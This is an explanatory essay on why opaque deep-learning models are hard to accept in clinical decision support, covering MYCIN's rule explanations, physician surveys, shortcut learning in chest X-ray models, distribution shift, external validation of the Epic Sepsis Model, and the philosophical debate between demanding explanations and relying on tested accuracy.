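# Why black-box deep learning is hard to accept in clinical decision support, and what physicians need to check its outputs

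## Clinical decision support before and after deep learning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Researchers have proposed such programs since the late 1950s. Many recent ones use deep learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until its outputs match labelled examples. Some of these programs do about as well as physicians on narrow tasks, but they do not give reasons that a physician could follow from the evidence to the advice. Engineers and physicians call such a model a black box, meaning that its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its maker keeps it secret. The argument over whether physicians can accept advice from a black box, and what they would need to catch its mistakes, began before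 deep learning.

Decision support has several uses, including diagnosis and prognosis. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* (Heyman, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sorts breathless patients at two Swedish emergency departments into four groups: acute heart failure, pneumonia, a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and everything else. *Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Acute Respiratory Failure, Ventilator Dependence, and Mortality* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 5,061 COPD patients to predict which would develop respiratory failure, become dependent on a ventilator, or die.

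*Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial system that advises intensive-care staff on ventilator settings. The system uses a physiological model to predict how each combination of settings would affect the patient. It then adds up penalties for competing harms, such as too much oxygen, too little oxygen or too much pressure, and recommends a step towards the lowest total. The screen shows the penalties as a hexagon so staff can see which harms the advice trades off against each other. Rees and colleagues did not test whether the hexagon improves staff decisions.

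The ventilator system can show its trade-offs because people wrote them into it. Several medical advice programs of the 1970s also used knowledge that people had written down, and the best-known of them could answer questions about that knowledge.

### MYCIN and its printed rules

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections of the blood and the membranes around the brain. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes its medical judgement as a set of about 400 rules. Each rule paired a short list of conditions (the premise) with the conclusion to draw if they held (the action). Each conclusion carried a certainty factor from -1 (known to be false) to 1 (known to be true).

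MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and tried to establish their conditions. If a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal, and MYCIN tried further rules or asked the physician. It recorded its goals, and the rules it had tried for each, as a tree. The physician could type WHY in reply to a question to move up the tree to the goal that the question served, or type HOW to move down to the evidence for something MYCIN had already concluded.

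Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays rule 037, with the conditions it has settled kept apart from the one it still needs. In paraphrase:

- **Settled:** the organism is gram-negative (a result of the standard stain for sorting bacteria), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen).
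- **Still needed:** that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital.
- **Conclusion if so:** strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

When the physician asks WHY a second time, MYCIN shows rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of its family and treats each match as a strong candidate, with a certainty of 0.9. The physician then asks HOW the program concluded that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the possibility that the organism grows only without oxygen. When the physician asks the same question about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

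That last reply is useful because it points to something the physician can check again under a microscope. A physician who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could find the step at fault, whether a misreported stain, a bad rule or a certainty factor of 0.8 that should have been 0.5. Scott and colleagues expected experts to use the explanation facility this way and to find rules that needed repair. The printout also had high faithfulness (the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output), because the rules it showed were the ones that had produced the conclusion.

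Readable rules also had limits. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) pointed out that users had to call up every rule separately to see the overall line of reasoning, and that the rules often left out the medical mechanism behind them. One rule recommended combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside but omitted the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, so a novice could read the rule without learning why it was true. Their prototype instead stored chains of causes (overactive parathyroid glands raise blood calcium, which leads to kidney stones) and adjusted the level of detail to the user's stated expertise.

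They also listed four purposes of explanations: finding errors while the system is being built, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching. The second and third aim to win users' acceptance. The list does not include helping a physician at the bedside notice wrong advice, and a persuasive explanation could make wrong advice harder to notice.

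### What physicians asked for

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians whether they wanted explanations from a computer consultant. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who answered a mailed questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

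| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible, for use at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
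| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -0.80 |

Physicians' top priority was that a system be able to explain its decisions. They also agreed more about this than about the demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis (the standard deviations were 0.80 and 1.31). The order of priorities was consistent across specialties and types of practice. After the course, participants' demands increased overall, but the order did not change.

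The -0.45 rating means that respondents did not insist on a program that never errs, much as they would not insist on a colleague who never errs. It does not mean they were indifferent to accuracy, and they were not asked how much of it they would give up for an explanation. Teach and Shortliffe therefore went beyond the ratings when they concluded that physicians "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", however accurate. Nearly half the sample had no computing experience, so many were describing a tool they had never used. The sample was also local and partly self-selected. Still, the survey's recommendations are recognisable today. They were that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and that its designers should accept that perfect accuracy is neither achievable nor expected.

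In 2018, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, and Martin Sepúlveda, formerly of IBM's Watson Research Laboratory, published an opinion essay in *JAMA* that set six requirements for decision support. The first, as reproduced by Rees and colleagues, is "Black boxes are unacceptable". Robeznieks, in *6 keys to improve AI for treatment choices*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), explains that users must understand the basis for any advice they receive. The other five require the system to save time and fit into the workflow, be simple to use without major training, reflect the questions physicians actually have, respect their expertise and aim to assist rather than replace them, and base its advice on sound, peer-reviewed science. Shortliffe and Sepúlveda also wanted monitoring that picks up near misses.

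Much of this tradition comes from one researcher, but *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* reports the same finding from elsewhere. It describes an antibiotic adviser in two Swiss hospital systems. In interviews and other qualitative research before its launch, physicians were reluctant to trust a system if they could not assess the path from diagnosis to proposal. The designers could easily show this path because their algorithm was simple enough to fit on a single screen, with the rule behind each option in a box beside it.

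### How a deep network turns an X-ray into probabilities

A deep network has no such rules to put in a box. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which estimates how likely it is that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD is a cause. It reads the X-ray with DenseNet-121, a standard design. Networks of this type work roughly as follows.

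1. The computer holds the X-ray as a grid of 512 by 512 brightness values, which makes 262,144 numbers.
2. The first layer slides small grids of numbers, the weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the products. One grid of weights might give large totals wherever a bright area borders a dark one. The totals form a new grid, in which the network sets negative values to zero.
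3. The next layer treats those new grids as its input and does the same again, and so on through more than a hundred layers. Later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.
4. What remains at the end is a list of numbers summarising the image. A final layer multiplies each of these by another weight and adds them up, which gives one score $z$ for each diagnosis. The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then squeezes the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.50 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

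The program sets its own weights during training. It compares its output with the correct label for each image, adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Jabbour and colleagues first trained their network to recognise findings that radiologists had named in two large public collections of X-rays. They then froze those weights and trained the last stage on their own patients. Their best version also used 326 yes-or-no features from the patient's record, covering vital signs, laboratory results and demographics.

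If a physician could type WHY here, the network could, in principle, print every weight and every multiplication it had carried out for this patient. The printout would be complete and accurate, but of no use to anyone. Rule 037 is a statement about bacteria that a microbiologist can dispute. A weight is a number such as 0.013 that is used in the calculation for every patient, and its effect depends on the other weights around it. Usually, no single part of the printout shows where the network classified a shadow as pneumonia. *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept "black box" medicine?* (Wang, Kaushal and Khullar, 2020) attributes the name "black box" to this combination of complex structure and millions of parameters.

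*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the researcher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. *Inference opacity* means experts cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input. *Training opacity* means they cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights, and it arises because learning is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Separate methods can explain an output after the fact, but researchers dispute whether these post hoc explanations are faithful.

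This opacity comes from complexity and is easily confused with opacity from trade secrecy. If a hospital buys a risk score made of ten items and ten weights from a company that refuses to reveal the weights, the score is a black box to its physicians, but the company could show them how it works by publishing the weights. Publishing every weight of a deep network would let outsiders test it more thoroughly, but physicians would still not have a reason for its advice. A law that compels disclosure therefore addresses secrecy but does little about complexity. Methods for analysing networks can help with complexity, but only if the vendor gives someone access to the model. A commercial deep network can easily have both problems.

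### How researchers score such a model

If physicians cannot follow the reasoning, they can at least ask how often the model is right. Three measures come up constantly.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the probability above which the model flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

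The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it has a convenient meaning. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Jabbour and colleagues report these medians for their combined model:

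| Diagnosis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 81% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Heart failure | 62% | 83% | 0.83 |
| COPD | 68% | 94% | 0.88 |

In a group of 1,000 patients with respiratory failure, 310 would have pneumonia if the rate matched that of the Michigan hospital that supplied the data. Based on the pneumonia row, the model would flag about 251 of the 310 and miss 59. It would also flag about 276 of the 690 without pneumonia, so roughly half of its pneumonia alerts would be false. Jabbour and colleagues set the threshold to produce about that proportion, and a hospital could choose a different threshold.

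These figures are uncertain because physicians determined the "correct" diagnosis by reading the charts afterwards. Two reviewers agreed on pneumonia 78% of the time, so some of the model's apparent errors may be cases on which physicians would differ. Jabbour and colleagues also compared the model with a randomly selected physician reviewer. The model's AUROC was 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.79 for heart failure, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for the physician. The model did better on COPD, at 0.89 against 0.78, although the ranges overlapped. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which is whether patients given a probability of 0.60 have the disease six times in ten.

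### One patient, one disagreement

Measures like these describe groups, but a physician has to treat one person at a time. Suppose a 68-year-old arrives at the emergency department short of breath. A deep network reads the chest X-ray and the patient's record and assigns 0.60 to pneumonia, 0.32 to heart failure and 0.08 to chronic lung disease. The physician has examined the patient and suspects heart failure.

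According to Heyman and colleagues, clinicians in emergency departments often mistake these three conditions for one another. In the earlier studies they cite, the emergency diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge summary in 54% to 88% of heart failure cases and 47% to 67% of pneumonia cases. The distinction matters because pneumonia is usually treated with antibiotics and heart failure with diuretics, which rid the body of excess fluid.

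The invented model differs from the Michigan one in a way that affects how to read it. Its three probabilities add up to 1, because its last step makes the diagnoses compete:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

Scores of 2.01, 1.39 and 0 give the probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 above. A model of this kind cannot show that a patient probably has two of the conditions. The Michigan network scores each diagnosis separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. In that study, 82 of the 1,618 patients had both pneumonia and heart failure.

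With MYCIN, the physician could have asked HOW and traced the conclusion back to a finding to re-examine. The network gives only three numbers. It may have detected a patch of infection that the physician overlooked, or it may have misclassified fluid from a failing heart as pneumonia, and the output would look the same in both cases.

### How many physicians use AI now

Physicians' use of AI has grown quickly. The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) states that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The underlying survey, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), drew 1,692 participants in January and early February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% reported at least one of 17 listed uses. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice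 offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so 38% to 72% is the fairer comparison, though the list of uses has grown since then and both figures rely on physicians' own reports.

Most of this use differs from the case of the 68-year-old's X-ray. The most common application, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which language models (programs that generate text) now do. Notes, discharge instructions and billing documents came next. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. When the AMA asked what would help physicians adopt an AI tool, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to validate the tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it.

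## How a model can be wrong without showing it

Physicians told the AMA they wanted validation, which usually means measuring a model's accuracy on patients with known diagnoses. A model can do well on such a test and still fail in use, with no sign of the failure in its output. The 68-year-old's 0.60 for pneumonia would look the same whether the network had detected infected lung or a marker that a technician left in the corner of the image. It would also look the same in a hospital where pneumonia is so rare that 0.60 is far too high.

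### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to use any pattern that reduces its error. This can include a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121 models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They then compared how well each model performed on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data (internal performance) and on patients from elsewhere (external performance). Researchers call the second test *external validation*.

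| Training data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The two smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The pooled network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks.

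The extra performance came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the pooled data, about nine in ten pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. AUROC measures how often a program ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it, so ranking patients by hospital alone would get most pairs right. Zech and colleagues built a program that did this without using the images, and its AUROC was 0.861.

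A network can easily identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. One trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the frame to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then tested whether this caused the problem. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with pneumonia in 5% overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored internally and the lower it scored in Indiana.

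Training and using a model in a single hospital does not remove the risk. A network also identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the location to predict it. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

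The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the method behind several models that seemed to detect the disease on X-rays. They took 408 positive images from a public collection compiled from journal figures and websites, and the negative images from NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

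DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with saliency maps, which are coloured overlays marking the image regions said to have influenced the output most. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. To check, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect. The test used a single pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the marker changed the output.

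These models probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because physicians diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

External validation catches shortcuts that exist at one hospital and not at another, but some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Physicians treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with that condition show a tube. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network could learn to detect the tube, do well at other hospitals, and then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. Treatment can also distort written records, as in pneumonia data where asthma appeared to protect patients.

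### Whether current imaging models still use shortcuts

These experiments are old, but newer models have a related problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add one disease while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiology readers judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers then added a single finding to X-rays that had shown none and measured how the scores of four publicly available models changed. Two were foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks.

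In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. The foundation model Ark+ relied on such shortcuts least, yet adding a lung mass still raised its score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once. That is true on average, but it is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia in a patient with heart failure, and the 68-year-old's physician needs to tell the two apart.

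The editing tool accounts for some of this effect. When Cooke and colleagues used it to add another disease, it often also enlarged the heart (in 35% to 50% of images for most diseases), so a higher score for an enlarged heart was sometimes correct. This is unlikely to explain the changes in hernia scores. The tested models are research models, and hospitals may be using commercial products that behave differently.

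Cooke and colleagues reduced the problem by adding edited images to the training data. Their model's AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the same real X-rays in internal validation, and 1% to 11% higher for five of six diseases in external testing. However, the new model tended to underrate one disease when another was present, which could matter for patients who have both pneumonia and heart failure.

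Better data collection also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray collections. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data does not necessarily help, presumably because a larger collection can contain the same shortcut many more times.

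### The same model in a different hospital

A model with no shortcuts can still mislead physicians after a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the patients or equipment in the model's training data and those at the hospital using it. The simplest shift is a change in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

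| | 30% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 270 | 45 |
| False positive results | 70 | 95 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 270/340 = 79% | 45/140 = 32% |

The model is equally good at both hospitals, but at the second there are far more healthy patients to produce false alarms. The chance that a positive result is right is its *positive predictive value* (PPV). With prevalence $p$,

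$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. They are right 95% of the time at the first hospital and 99% at the second.

Real differences between hospitals can be larger. Zech and colleagues set their pooled network's threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. Its positive results were correct 49% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.3% of the time in Indiana. Specificity was also lower in Indiana (23%, compared with 45% at Mount Sinai), but most of the drop came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia there. Even at 45% specificity, only about 1.8% of the positives in Indiana would have been correct.

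The same arithmetic applies to a probability on a screen. Suppose the 68-year-old's 0.60 is accurate for a hospital where 30% of breathless patients have pneumonia. A probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5 (0.60/0.40), and the hospital's starting odds are 0.43 (0.30/0.70), so this patient's X-ray and record have multiplied the odds by 3.5. At a hospital where 5% have pneumonia, the starting odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 3.5 gives 0.18, a probability of about 0.16. The network would still display 0.60 there, because its weights reflect the old prevalence. (The calculation assumes that patients with and without pneumonia otherwise look alike at both hospitals.)

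Other shifts change sensitivity and specificity themselves, for example when patients are older, have more diseases at once or are scanned on a different machine. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* covers 91 studies of models that predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before onset. It fell to 0.783 when researchers tested models at other hospitals and on each patient's whole stay. A second measure adds points for timely alerts and subtracts points for late or false ones, and a model that never raises an alert scores zero. The median on this measure fell from 0.381 in internal tests to -0.164 in external ones.

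### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had published a thorough test of it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and could trigger an alert when the score passed a threshold.

Epic's model was a logistic regression, not a deep network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model was a black box because Epic kept the details proprietary, not because it was complex.

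Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert is most useful when clinicians have not treated a patient's sepsis promptly, and the model flagged only 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

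In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model can do well on that definition by detecting that a clinician already suspects sepsis. Performance fell when the Michigan team discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh does not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

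A later analysis, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), also lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely causes. A physician who could read the weights might have spotted this, since an alert that depends on an antibiotic order is of little use to the person who placed it.

Other hospitals have had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three external studies of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis,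 more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the combined studies mostly covered its first-generation models. This is a fair point about the sepsis model, since Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment, and it performed better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, they used whichever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases at each.

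| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (out of 100) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. A score of 20 would also trigger an alert in Michigan but fall well below the threshold at the other three hospitals. A physician who moved between these hospitals would have to relearn what the score meant.

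The second version is secret, and it would not be easy to follow even if it were published in full, because it combines many small decision trees and uses 66 features. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

The second version's results also depend on whether researchers score each hospitalisation or each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when only the highest relevant score for each hospitalisation counted. It was 0.62 when predictions were assessed hour by hour, as clinicians would see them, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues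 found a smaller drop with a similar approach, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model.

### Groups that an average hides

Tuttle and colleagues also divided their patients by age. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended as a starting point.

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
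|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62% | 88% | 0.86 |

The overall figures don't describe the youngest or oldest patients well. Among patients under 34, the model missed about 35 of the 54 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 35%, even though the AUROC for this group was slightly above average. The model ranked young patients well, but few of them reached the threshold of 25, so a lower threshold for this group would have caught more cases. With only 54 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

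Among patients over 69, the ranking itself was worse, and the model flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis. The overall AUROC of 0.86 probably hides this for the same reason that Zech and colleagues' pooled network scored so well. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a model can correctly order many pairs of patients with and without sepsis by ranking old patients above young ones, which doesn't help a physician on a ward where everyone is over 70.

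Performance was similar for men and women and broadly similar across racial groups. Wong and colleagues also found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from the groups' sepsis rates. Both studies concern a risk score calculated from patient records, and an image model could have different weaknesses.

### What a physician could notice from one output

A physician can notice a possible error when an output conflicts with something they can check. If a network gives a low probability of a collapsed lung but the collapse is plain on the X-ray, the physician can overrule it. If a sepsis alert arrives an hour after the physician ordered antibiotics for sepsis, it is clearly late. In harder cases, such as the 68-year-old's, the conflict shows only that either the physician or the model is wrong.

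A physician can also account for low prevalence when interpreting a single patient's result, but only if they know how common the disease is on their ward and how sensitive and specific the model is there, and the model's output includes none of this information.

A shortcut is harder to notice when it leads to the answer the physician expected. Suppose a network gives a high probability of pneumonia because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, and the physician suspects pneumonia because the patient is too ill to leave the bed. The two agree, so the physician has no reason to look further, even if both are wrong. Joseph Janizek, who worked with DeGrave on the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that a handful of X-rays can make a system seem to behave well and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

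Someone must compare many outputs with what happened to the patients to discover that a model relies on which hospital or scanner the data came from, loses accuracy at a new site or performs poorly in one age group. Missed cases are the hardest for a physician to see, because there is no alert to question. Tuttle and colleagues found the missed sepsis cases in young patients by going through 7,647 hospitalisations, which included only 54 sepsis cases.

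## The argument that physicians must see reasons, and the case for relying on tested accuracy

A black box can be wrong about a patient without any sign of it in the output. Some philosophers and physicians conclude that physicians should not rely on one unless they can see the reasons for its advice. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every model is wrong about some patients.
2. The physician answers for the decision and so must catch those errors.
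3. Catching an error requires access to the grounds of the output, meaning the findings behind it and why they count as evidence.
4. A deep network offers no grounds that a physician can assess.
5. Physicians should therefore not rely on deep networks.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the demand for explanations the Explanation View. Under the opposing Validation View, physicians may use a black box's output if the system has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and medical devices. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

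### Which errors a physician should catch

Deep networks make mistakes, but so do physicians and models simple enough for a person to read, so errors alone do not count against deep networks in particular. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) hold that a physician may use the most accurate tool available, even if the theory behind it later turns out to be wrong.

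No physician could catch every error, even with a full account of the model's calculation. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 0.60 probability of pneumonia, about 40 of them will not have it. Their X-rays and records may look like those of the other 60, and the calculation might contain no mistake. Physicians are more likely to catch errors that come from bad evidence, such as a marker in the corner of the X-ray, or from missing evidence, such as an examination finding that nobody entered in the record.

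A physician can answer for a decision without guaranteeing its result. Blackman and Veerapen point out that good decisions can lead to bad outcomes, and they judge physicians by whether they decided reasonably. Physicians already act on individual results they cannot explain. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of blood tests, where the chemical reactions are understood in general but nobody can explain an individual result. Amann and colleagues still favour explanations, partly because software can often list the features that mattered most for one patient, which a blood test cannot do. A physician can check that list for an odd pattern that suggests a false prediction.

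The demand for reasons is most pressing when the physician and the model disagree. One author whom Blackman and Veerapen quote calls this a "rationally irresolvable situation", and the 68-year-old's case looks like one. Blackman and Veerapen answer that physicians can consult a model without having to agree with it, and that many critics write as if using a black box meant letting it decide. That complaint is fair, but a physician who suspects heart failure still doesn't know how much weight to give the network's 0.60 for pneumonia.

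### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 essay that accuracy matters more than explanation. Physicians often cannot explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although researchers are still unsure why it works. Evidence that patients improved was enough to justify both. London applies the same standard to software. A less accurate model leaves more patients with a missed or mistaken diagnosis, so anyone who prefers it for its readability has to show that patients gain something in return. Without that gain, London considers a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this phrase and disputes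 it.

Reasons can also convince physicians and still be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. London notes that clinical trials showed the theory was false. Pierce and colleagues cite the similar case of dopamine, which doctors used to give to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because it makes patients produce more urine. Physicians stopped after randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

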